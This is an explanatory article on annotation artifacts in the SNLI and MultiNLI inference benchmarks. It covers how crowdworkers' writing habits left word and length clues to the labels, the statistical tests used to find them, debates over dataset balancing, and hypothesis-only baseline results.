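# Annotation artifacts in MultiNLI and other natural language inference benchmarks, and what high scores on them showed

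## The inference task, the MultiNLI corpus and its rising scores

In natural language inference (NLI), a computer program takes two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies how the second relates to the first. The correct label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it may be either. Two large English datasets, the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), became the standard tests, and their makers intended the scores to measure language understanding. Scores on MultiNLI rose from about 65% in 2017 to about 92% by the start of 2022. From 2018 on, researchers found that part of this success came from annotation artifacts, which are patterns left by the data collection method that make it possible to predict the label without the intended reasoning.

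*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SNLI, illustrates the labels with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the caption gives neither the dogs' age nor their reason for running. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because a dog cannot run and sit at once. This last label is correct only if both sentences describe the same animals at the same moment. Without that assumption, almost no pair of sentences would be a contradiction, because the second could be true of different animals.

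### Earlier textual entailment contests

The task is older than these datasets, and for years it was usually called recognizing textual entailment (RTE). FraCaS, a 1996 set of premise-hypothesis pairs, tested whether a program could perform particular types of reasoning. PASCAL, a European research network, then ran a series of contests. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini organised the first, whose workshop met in Southampton in April 2005 (*Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, 2005). As *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) explains, the organisers had a more practical aim than FraCaS. Many applications need some inference from text, and the contests tested programs built for different applications on the same sentence pairs, which were drawn from those applications' datasets.

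The contests defined entailment more loosely than logicians do. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* uses Dagan's definition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. SNLI's instructions replaced "most likely" with "definitely", but they still told workers to use their knowledge of the world.

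Each contest's dataset held fewer than a thousand examples, too few to train a neural network. This was a main reason for building SNLI. The 2014 dataset SICK was bigger, with 4,500 training pairs, but Bowman and colleagues noted that its partly automatic construction had introduced spurious patterns. They also wanted to avoid labels that depended on guessing whether the premise and hypothesis described the same event. For example, a premise that a boat sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis that a boat sank in the Atlantic are a contradiction if they refer to the same boat, and neutral if they refer to different boats.

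### How crowdworkers wrote the examples

For SNLI, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, saw the caption of a photo but not the photo. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each new caption became a hypothesis, with the original caption as its premise and the instruction the worker had followed as its label. The worker therefore knew the label before writing the sentence, which led to the artifacts. The procedure also made the three labels equally common. Because both sentences described the same scene, "the dog" in a hypothesis could be assumed to mean the dog in the caption.

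About 2,500 workers wrote 570,152 pairs this way. The hypotheses average about 8 words and the premises about 14. A help page warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which the researchers had caught a few of them doing.

The researchers then checked about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set. Four more workers, from a pool of about 30 trusted ones, labeled each of these pairs. If a label got at least three of the five votes, counting the writer's own, it became the gold label, which is the one treated as correct.

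Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, kept this method for MultiNLI but changed the premises. SNLI's premises were photo captions, which describe concrete visible scenes and leave out much of English. Modal verbs such as "might" and "should" occur in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development examples but in 28% of MultiNLI's. For verbs of belief, the figures are under 1% and 19%. The best models were also already within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, so it no longer showed which of the good models were better.

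MultiNLI takes its premises from ten genres. Five of them supply training examples: fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine *Slate*, telephone conversations and travel guides. The other five appear only in the development and test data: the 9/11 Commission's report, face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and *Verbatim*, a magazine about language. Test examples from the first group form the matched test set, and those from the second form the mismatched set, which measures how well a model handles genres absent from its training data. The corpus has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training. The development and test sets have 20,000 each, half matched and half mismatched.

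On a platform called Hybrid, 387 workers wrote the hypotheses, using five versions of the instructions to suit the genres. For each premise, they again had to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Some hypotheses nearly copy the premise. In a premise from the 9/11 report, an air traffic controller "received" a third transmission from a plane, and in the entailed hypothesis the controller "got" it. Other pairs take more thought. The premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian" is paired with "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy", which is neutral by majority vote, though one checker called it an entailment. In an example from the conversations, the premise "Met my first girlfriend that way" is contradicted by "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later."

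As in SNLI, every development and test example has five labels. All five agree on 58.2% of the examples, compared with 58.3% in SNLI. A single worker's label matches the gold label 88.7% of the time. The checkers outvoted the writer on 5.6% of the examples. Another 1.8% had no label with three votes, and the standard evaluation leaves these out. The training pairs carry only the writer's label, which presumably would also fail to get a majority on about 7% of them. Williams and colleagues had expected more disagreement on abstract writing than on captions, and they took the similar figures as a sign that the workers understood the task in the same way.

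### From bags of words to pretrained models

Always guessing the most common label would score about 35% on MultiNLI. The simplest model that Williams and colleagues trained was a continuous bag of words. It represents each word as a list of numbers (an embedding) learned from how people use that word, adds up the embeddings in each sentence and feeds the two sums to a small classifier. It ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". It still got 64.7% of the MultiNLI test examples right, and a version trained on SNLI scored 80.6% on SNLI.

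Models that processed words in order scored higher. A bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that goes through a sentence one word at a time in both directions and updates a running summary, reached about 67%. ESIM (Enhanced Sequential Inference Model) also uses LSTMs but adds attention, a mechanism that matches each word of one sentence with related words in the other. It reached 72.2%. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) then reported on a contest in which five teams had to encode each sentence as a single list of numbers before comparing the two. The best entry, which combined the predictions of several models, got 74.9% on both test sets.

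The larger gains came with pretraining, in which a network learns from ordinary unlabelled text before it sees examples of the task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described the model that became the usual starting point. BERT is a transformer, a network built mainly from attention layers, and its larger version has 340 million adjustable parameters. The researchers pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, hiding 15% of the words (or pieces of words) and training the network to predict them from the context on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original text.

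The second stage is fine-tuning. The researchers joined the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a special marker in front and a separator between them. The network's last layer produces a vector *C* for that marker, which is 1,024 numbers long in the larger version. Multiplying *C* by a matrix *W* with three rows gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training on the labelled pairs adjusts the whole network to raise the probability of the correct label. Only *W*, which has about 3,000 numbers, is new, and the rest of the network starts from its pretrained values. A model trained in these two stages is called a fine-tuned encoder.

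The smaller BERT scored 84.6% on the matched test set and the larger one 86.7%. OpenAI's GPT, a pretrained transformer that processes text only from left to right, had reached 82.1% a few months earlier.

By then MultiNLI was part of GLUE, a collection of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) put together from existing datasets. Four of the tasks are inference tasks, including one that merges the old RTE contest data and reduces the labels to two, entailment and not entailment. MultiNLI has the most training data of the nine. Its test labels are private, so researchers upload their models' predictions to a website, which scores them, averages the scores across tasks and ranks the entries on a public leaderboard. GLUE also includes a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples that experts wrote to test particular points, such as double negation. This set is meant for analysing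 errors and doesn't count towards the ranking.

The best average score on the GLUE leaderboard rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 on 24 May 2019, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the leaderboard from 1 January 2022, when the paper's own model, Vega v1, ranked first with an average of 91.3. The best entry on MultiNLI was Microsoft's Turing NLR v5, a model with up to 5.4 billion parameters.

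| Model | MultiNLI accuracy in % (matched / mismatched) | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous bag of words (2017) | 64.7 (both sets together) | Williams and colleagues |
| Bidirectional LSTM (2017) | 67.0 / 67.6 | Nangia and colleagues |
| ESIM (2017) | 72.2 (both sets together) | Williams and colleagues |
| Best contest entry (2017) | 74.9 / 74.9 | Nangia and colleagues |
| OpenAI GPT (2018) | 82.1 / 81.4 | Devlin and colleagues |
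| BERT, smaller version (2018) | 84.6 / 83.4 | Devlin and colleagues |
| BERT, larger version (2018) | 86.7 / 85.9 | Devlin and colleagues |
| BigBird, a BERT variant trained on several tasks (2019) | 87.9 / 87.4 | Nangia and Bowman |
| T5 (by January 2022) | 92.2 / 91.9 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Vega v1 (by January 2022) | 92.1 / 91.9 | Zhong and colleagues |
| Turing NLR v5 (by January 2022) | 92.6 / 92.4 | Zhong and colleagues |
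| Human estimate (2019) | 92.0 / 92.8 | Nangia and Bowman |

### The human score

The last row comes from crowdworkers. Nangia and Bowman gave each worker short instructions and 20 practice examples, and turned away anyone who got fewer than 65% of those right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test examples, and the majority vote counted as the human answer. Nangia and Bowman called the result conservative, since the workers were not experts and had little training.

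The human score is generous in one respect, because it comes from a panel of five annotators. In the original validation, a single worker's label matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, and even that figure is slightly inflated because the worker's own vote helped decide the gold label. Compared with a single annotator, the larger BERT model was only two or three points behind in 2018.

Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining* announced that Turing NLR v5 was the first model to reach human parity on MultiNLI, scoring 92.5 against 92.4 for humans. Those numbers match averages over the two test sets. The model was 0.6 points ahead of the human panel on the matched set and 0.4 behind on the mismatched one. A score of 92% on 500 examples has a margin of sampling error of about 2.4 points either way (at 95% confidence), so these gaps are too small to show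 whether the model or the panel was better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) makes a similar criticism of SuperGLUE, the harder successor to GLUE, where some of the human scores rest on 100 examples per task.

Some of the panel's errors are probably not errors of understanding. When all five of Nangia and Bowman's workers agreed on an example, their answer was right 98.5% of the time on the matched set and 99.2% on the mismatched set. BERT scored 96.4% and 90.8% on those examples. The difference between BERT's two scores is hard to interpret because there were so few examples, but at least on the mismatched set, BERT missed examples that people found clear.

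People also needed far less practice than BERT. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on 500 MultiNLI examples instead of 393,000, its accuracy on the matched set fell to 61.8%. With 5,000 examples, it was 76.4%. The MultiNLI training set therefore supplied much of what BERT needed to approach the human score.

### Why the score seemed to measure understanding

Researchers saw inference as a test of understanding before the RTE contests began. According to *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Cleo Condoravdi and colleagues argued in 2003 that any evaluation of a language understanding system needs an inference test, because inference calls for many different kinds of reasoning. By 2017 researchers were making stronger claims. Nangia and colleagues wrote that a system that does well at NLI "needs to handle nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding".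 The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, whom the 2018 paper also quotes, went further that year, saying that solving the task perfectly "entails human level understanding of language".

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) justifies using NLI as a benchmark by the range of skills it requires. To label arbitrary sentence pairs correctly, a reader has to deal with word meaning, quantifiers such as "all" and "few", tense, pronouns and ambiguous grammar. An NLI model also only has to choose among three labels, so a failure should reflect poor understanding, whereas a translation system can fail because it writes badly. In the 2017 contest, every entry did about as well on the mismatched genres as on the matched ones, which Nangia and colleagues took as a sign that the models had learned representations of meaning that did not depend much on the domain.

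In the most careful version of the case, Williams and colleagues argued that any model with good sentence understanding could learn NLI with little extra effort, and that any model without it would fail on at least some typical examples. But a model can fail on some typical examples and still score 85%. Goldberg's claim is about solving the task perfectly, which no model had done. Inferring understanding from a high score also requires assuming that the test examples are hard to get right without it. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* questioned that assumption, arguing that if biases in the data let a model do well without reasoning from the premise, the datasets may not test what researchers wanted them to test.

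By the end of 2018, fine-tuned encoders scored within five to seven points of a human panel on a task that was supposed to require nearly every part of understanding a sentence. Yet classifiers given only the hypothesis could get far more than a third of the labels right, and high-scoring models mislabeled short, plain sentence pairs that few readers would hesitate over.

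## How the writing task left clues to the label

The workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI knew the label before they wrote each sentence, and they had to write three sentences for every premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) argued that workers coped by relying on a few habits, which left recognisable words in their sentences. One of their SNLI examples has the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker counted the people and left out their sex: "There are at least three people on a loading dock." For the neutral sentence, the worker added a motive: "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." For the contradiction, the worker used "not": "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

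Annotation artifacts make some kinds of sentence too common under one label, so a model can use "at least", "to help" and "not" to guess the label without the premise. The individual examples can still be labeled correctly, as all three are here.

### Habits for each label

The safest way to write something definitely true is to say less than the premise does. In SNLI, entailed hypotheses often have a general word where the premise has a specific one, such as "animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar" or "outdoors" for "beach". Workers also replaced exact numbers with "some" or "at least", and replaced "man" or "woman" with "person" or "human".

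A neutral sentence needs a detail that the premise neither confirms nor rules out. Workers added adjectives such as "tall" and "sad" and superlatives such as "first" and "favorite". They also added reasons or purposes, which made "because" more common.

To write contradictions, many workers used a negation such as "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Others picked something incompatible with the scene. Sleeping people can't do most of the things that captions describe, and "naked" contradicts any mention of clothes. Gururangan and colleagues attributed the frequency of "cat" in contradictions to the many photos of dogs. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* gives a similar account. Of the ten contradiction words on its SNLI list, three refer to sleep and four ("Nobody", "alone", "no" and "empty") deny that someone or something is there. The instructions didn't guide workers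 towards less obvious contradictions or reward them for finding any.

Gururangan and colleagues inferred these habits from word counts and said annotators may have been trying to save time. The instructions may also have suggested some of the words. SNLI's guidelines illustrated the labels with the caption about two dogs running through a field. The entailed sentence calls the dogs "animals", says they are "outdoors" and omits their number. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in SNLI. The neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and the contradiction puts the pets on a couch. "Couch" was later found to be associated with contradiction too. But "nobody" and "cat" do not appear in the example, so priming cannot explain all of the associations.

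Language models show much the same habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral and had each write hypotheses for a third of the training premises. GPT-4's entailments often contained "person" and "outdoors", its neutral sentences "friends" and "enjoying", and its contradictions "sleeping" and "cat". Two of the words typical of Llama's neutral sentences, "Someone" and "catch", came from the neutral example in the prompt, which supports the priming explanation. The models were not under time pressure, so time pressure is probably not the whole cause. Asking for one true, one possible and one false sentence seems to encourage these word choices.

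The comparison is imperfect because the models were trained on human writing and may have seen SNLI itself. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the models' and the workers' hypotheses for the same premise and label, which makes direct copying unlikely. The models were also more repetitive than people. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs. A simple classifier using only the ten most informative words could label over 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label. The models repeated themselves partly because each prompt was separate, so a model had no access to its earlier hypotheses.

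### Measuring how strongly a word predicts a label

To find the telltale words, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

Here p(word, label) is the proportion of hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. The denominator is the proportion we would expect if the word and label were unrelated. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means the two occur together more often than they would by chance.

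Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and 60 of them contain "never", of which 45 are contradictions, 9 are neutral and 6 are entailments. Then p(word, label) for contradiction is 45/3,000, or 0.015. Multiplying the word's overall proportion (60/3,000, or 0.02) by the label's (one third) gives about 0.0067. Dividing 0.015 by that product gives a ratio of 2.25, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 0.81. For the neutral label, the ratio is 0.45 and the PMI is −0.80.

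Rare words distort this measure. A word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a ratio of 3 and a PMI of 1.10, which would rank it above "never". Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating. The rare word's counts for the three labels go from 1, 0 and 0 to 101, 100 and 100, and its PMI drops to nearly zero. The PMI of "never" also falls, to about 0.19 in this tiny dataset, but is now well above the rare word's.

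In MultiNLI, the five words with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) for entailment are "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various". The neutral list includes "because", which occurs in 4.1% of neutral training hypotheses, "many" (2.2%) and "popular" (0.7%). Negations such as "no", "never" and "nothing" are strong signs of contradiction, but even the most frequent of the top five contradiction words occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. There are many such clues, but each covers only a small part of the data.

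*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* uses a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

In the invented dataset, this share is 45/60, or 75%, for "never" and contradiction. When the labels are equally common, the share ranks words in the same order as PMI without smoothing. To exclude coincidences, the paper lists only words that occur at least five times and sorts them by frequency. In its SNLI list, 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" and all 52 of "Nobody" are in contradictions. The pattern holds in the full training set, where Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, counted 2,368 contradictions containing "nobody" and only 13 examples with the word under other labels.

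*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* also compares SNLI with Multiple Premise Entailment, a dataset that took its hypotheses from existing photo captions and had annotators choose only the labels. Its most skewed words are much closer to an even split than those in SNLI. "Sitting", the most frequent contradiction word on the list, has that label 51% of the time. This supports the view that writing sentences to fit a label caused the skew in SNLI. Other methods can leave other clues. For FrameNet Plus, a program replaced words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often made a sentence ungrammatical. Among sampled hypotheses that a model labelled correctly without the premise, 88% of the entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

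Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied the same measure to MultiNLI in *HypoNLI*. The table gives the three words most skewed toward each label, among those that occur in at least 500 SNLI or 200 MultiNLI training examples. A capital letter means the word began the sentence. If a word had no association with the label, its figure would be about 33%.

| Label | SNLI: share of uses with this label | MultiNLI: share of uses with this label |
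| --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | outdoors 78.8%, sport 75.1%, instrument 74.4% | Several 54.7%, Yes 54.4%, various 53.7% |
| Neutral | vacation 91.0%, winning 89.9%, favorite 88.7% | addition 69.6%, also 68.6%, locals 65.7% |
| Contradiction | Nobody 99.7%, No 95.8%, cats 93.4% | None 85.4%, refused 80.5%, never 79.0% |

The skew is weaker in MultiNLI for every label, especially entailment. One likely reason is that its premises come from ten genres, so a word such as "outdoors" is not a safe generalisation for most premises. Phrases can be stronger clues than single words. In MultiNLI, 92.4% of hypotheses with "There are no" are contradictions, and 81.4% of those with "They wanted to" are neutral, which fits the habit of adding a motive. Together, these clues let classifiers given only the hypotheses label more than half of MultiNLI correctly.

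### Sentence length

The habits also affected sentence length. Adding a detail lengthens a sentence, and generalising tends to shorten it. Gururangan and colleagues found that the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. Someone who knew only the length of such a hypothesis could therefore guess its label correctly more than a third of the time.

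Some workers may have written entailed hypotheses just by deleting words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. MultiNLI shows a similar pattern. Hypothesis length also predicts the label in both datasets, but less strongly in MultiNLI, and Gururangan and colleagues again suggested its variety of genres as the reason.

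### Competency problems

"Nobody" is an obvious artifact, but many words are only slightly skewed toward a label, and it is harder to say when a skew counts as a fault in the data. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a task that requires language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. They called a task a competency problem if no feature on its own carries information about the label. For a dataset with three equally common labels, that means p(label | word) should be one third for every word.

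They argue that meaning comes from how words combine. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader does not judge a review by that word alone, because it may follow "not" or be sarcastic. A model that relies on the correlation has learned how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review, and may still not understand how English expresses an opinion. The assumption that one word should reveal very little about the label is easier to accept for NLI, where the label describes a relation between two sentences.

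Gardner and colleagues then modelled how biased writers produce artifacts. In the model, a person draws examples from an ideal source in which every word is equally common under two labels. If an example combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, the person rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Of the examples with that word, all those with the favoured label survive, but only a fraction 1 − *r* of the others do. The favoured label's share is therefore

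1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*)

With no rejection, the share is 50%. It rises to 67% when *r* is one half and to 100% when *r* is 1. With three labels, if the person rejects the other two equally often, the share is 1 / (3 − 2*r*). A word would reach a 60% share if the person rejected two thirds of the examples that paired it with another label. Gardner and colleagues used rejection as a rough description of the result and did not claim that workers think this way.

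Collecting more data does not help in this model, because the expected share depends on *r* and not on the number of examples. A larger dataset only makes the estimate of the bias more precise. More writers help if their habits are unrelated, because one person's bias can then cancel another's. Shared habits do not cancel, and SNLI's writers all worked from the same instructions, so having many of them gave little protection against any habit that the dog example encouraged.

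To decide whether a word's skew could be chance, Gardner and colleagues used a standard test for proportions:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the observed share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is the expected share. The denominator is the typical size of chance variation, so *z* is the difference between the observed and expected shares as a multiple of that size.

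A word that occurs 1,000 times, 600 of them in contradictions, has a 60% share where one third is expected. The difference is 0.267 and the denominator is 0.0149, so *z* is about 17.9. If the word occurs only 100 times with the same share, the denominator rises to 0.0471 and *z* falls to about 5.7. With 50 occurrences, *z* is 4.0. Unsmoothed PMI is the same in all three cases because it depends only on the share.

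SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so testing them all at an ordinary significance threshold would produce many false positives. Gardner and colleagues divided their 1% significance level by the number of words, which puts the cut-off near *z* = 5. The word with 100 occurrences passes this cut-off, but the one with 50 doesn't. In *CKBP v2*, Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure to look for artifacts among the 3,852 words of their dataset of commonsense statements.

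In SNLI, the test flagged far more words than expected from the PMI-based lists. "For" and "to", very common words with a modest skew, have the highest *z* values for the neutral label. Both often introduce a purpose, so they fit the habits described above. For entailment, "there" has the highest value.

Such slight correlations also affected models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that had been fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 lowest among the words assigned to that label. On average, the model gave the label a higher probability for the first group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. However, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

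### Whether every correlation is spurious

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objected that single words would predict labels even in examples written and chosen without bias. Eisenstein imagined a small language of food reviews, with sentences such as "the pizza is delicious" and "the sushi isn't delicious". If reviewers say "is delicious" more often than "isn't delicious", then "delicious" predicts a positive review. For every word to be uninformative, "is" and "isn't" must be equally common in positive reviews and equally common in negative ones, and the choice of food must be unrelated to the opinion. Real text will almost never meet these conditions, and a larger grammar adds more conditions.

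In the perfectly balanced version of this language, neither "isn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label on its own, yet changing either one reverses the opinion. A word can therefore matter even if it appears equally often with each label. Eisenstein was more concerned about words like "pizza". If reviewers like pizza, the word predicts a positive review, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change the opinion. Such a correlation may disappear or reverse with a different group of reviewers. Identifying which words affect the opinion requires knowledge of the task, which word counts don't provide.

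Negation words in NLI are mostly relevant to the label, though they don't determine it on their own. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The second is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label would produce the label in question. In one example, the premise states that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the contradictory hypothesis is "The differential will not grow." Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary there. It is not sufficient, because plenty of sentences with "not" agree with their premises. A good model therefore has to use the word and check what it negates. Joshi and colleagues accepted that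 the correlation between negation and contradiction also comes partly from workers' fondness for negation.

These objections weaken the claim that every correlation is spurious more than they weaken the test. A high *z* shows that a word's labels are uneven, but not why. Some unevenness would probably remain however NLI data were collected. A vague sentence is true in more situations than a specific one, so words like "animal" should lean towards entailment whoever writes the hypotheses. The 99.7% figure for "Nobody" is much harder to explain this way. A caption about a man alone on a beach entails "Nobody is with him", and workers could have written many sentences like that but almost never did.

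### Whether balancing can remove the clues

Researchers could add, remove or reweight examples until each word is equally common under every label, but simply deleting examples can create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if researchers removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in neutral and entailed sentences, and would then indicate that the label is not contradiction.

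Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argued that even careful balancing cannot succeed completely. In their first example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, as the competency assumption requires. A model can still get every phrase right by memorising the pairs of words. It will then get "not very good" wrong because it has learned that "very good" is positive, and it can only guess at "good" by itself.

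Balancing pairs of words as well would leave nothing to learn in this small set, because each pair would have to occur equally often with positive and negative labels. Longer texts would leave more to learn, but not once the balancing covers every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz and Stanovsky left open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones.

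Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubted that removing all the correlations is desirable. Readers rely on defaults when a text leaves something out, for example that people are usually happy to receive a gift. A dataset in which gifts please and disappoint people equally often would not teach that default. The argument is stronger for common sense of this kind than for "cat" as a sign of contradiction, which is a fact about SNLI from which a model learns nothing useful about cats. They agreed that partial balancing can help models generalise, but objected to treating complete balance as the goal.

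Serrano and colleagues tried balancing the real datasets. They weighted SNLI's training examples to divide 3,866 words as evenly as possible among the labels. On average, a word's share for each label differed from the overall share by 5.7 percentage points before reweighting and 4.0 afterwards. But for a random sample of 200 two-word sequences, the average difference rose from 5.9 points to 12.2, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument would suggest. In MultiNLI, the method raised the average for single words from only 2.2 points to 8.4. These averages cover words in premises as well as hypotheses. Premise words are nearly balanced by design because each premise was meant to receive one hypothesis per label, which helps keep the averages low.

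The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the reweighted SNLI data. They compared its accuracy on test examples where a skewed word had its usual label and on those where the word had another label. The model was still more accurate on the usual ones, and the probability of so large a gap by chance was below one in ten trillion. This evidence of bias was overwhelming, though weaker than for models trained on the original data.

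Serrano and colleagues suggested that the two-word sequences may have brought the bias back into the model. They also pointed to a lack of variety. Balancing the 2,368 contradictions with "nobody" against the 13 other examples requires counting each of the 13 about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Even with that weighting, the model has only 13 examples of how a sentence with "nobody" can be something other than a contradiction.

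## Predicting the label without the premise

Most clue words occur in only a small share of MultiNLI's hypotheses. At about the same time, three groups trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone to measure how well all the clues together predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues tested SNLI and MultiNLI, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* covers ten datasets, and Tsuchiya (2018) tested SNLI and SICK in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*.

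The researcher deletes the premise from every training and test example and trains a classifier from scratch on the training hypotheses and their labels. The classifier labels the test hypotheses, and the researcher compares its accuracy with the score for always guessing the most common label. If the hypotheses contained no clues to the label, the two scores should be about equal. As Tsuchiya points out, "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from a premise about two boys swimming there and contradicts one about two women, so the hypothesis alone does not determine the label.

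### Scores from the hypotheses alone

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a ready-made classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences, to predict labels from the hypothesis alone. It was correct on 67.0% of SNLI's test set, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, compared with about 35% for guessing. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Williams and colleagues had trained a bag-of-words model on MultiNLI with both sentences, and it scored 64.7%, so adding the premise raised the accuracy of simple models like these by only about 12 points.

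Tsuchiya used a Naive Bayes classifier, which makes it easy to see how weak clues add up. For each label, it calculates

P(label) × P(word₁ | label) × P(word₂ | label) × … × P(wordₙ | label)

and it chooses the label with the largest result. P(word | label) measures how common the word is in training hypotheses with that label. Suppose the labels are equally common and a hypothesis has three words that are each twice as common in contradictions as under either other label. One such word would make contradiction 50% likely. With all three, the product for contradiction is eight times as large as for each other label, and the probability rises to 80%.

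This classifier scored 63.3% on SNLI. It got 68% of the entailments right, and 61% of both the neutral examples and the contradictions, so its success did not depend on negation words alone. On SICK, it labelled nearly everything neutral and scored 56.7%, the same as always guessing neutral. Both datasets start from photo captions, but SICK's makers derived its sentences with hand-written rules, which Tsuchiya suggested may explain the difference. SICK's training set is also less than 1% the size of SNLI's, which gives a classifier less chance to learn any clues.

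Pretrained models can predict the label from the hypothesis more accurately than fastText did. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) trained twelve models on MultiNLI hypotheses, and the best, a version of T5, reached 61.7%. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured 54.3% with a simple classifier, which is close to fastText's score. A hypothesis-only score is a minimum for how well the label can be predicted without the premise, since a stronger classifier may find clues that a weaker one missed.

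### Ten datasets compared

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* sorts its datasets into three groups by how the examples were produced. In elicited datasets, people wrote a hypothesis to fit each label. In judged datasets, people only labeled hypotheses that came from existing text or a program. In recast datasets, a program converted data from another language task into premise-hypothesis pairs. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM that encoded only the hypothesis. The MultiNLI figures come from the development sets.

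| Group | Dataset | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) | Always guessing the most common label (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicited | SNLI | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| Elicited | MultiNLI, matched / mismatched | 55.5 / 55.2 | 35.5 / 35.2 |
| Judged | SciTail (school science) | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| Judged | JOCI (common sense) | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| Judged | SICK | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Judged | Add-one RTE (one adjective added or removed) | 85.3 | 85.3 |
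| Judged | Multiple Premise Entailment | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Recast | SPR (properties of participants in an event) | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| Recast | FrameNet Plus (paraphrases) | 61.1 | 57.5 |
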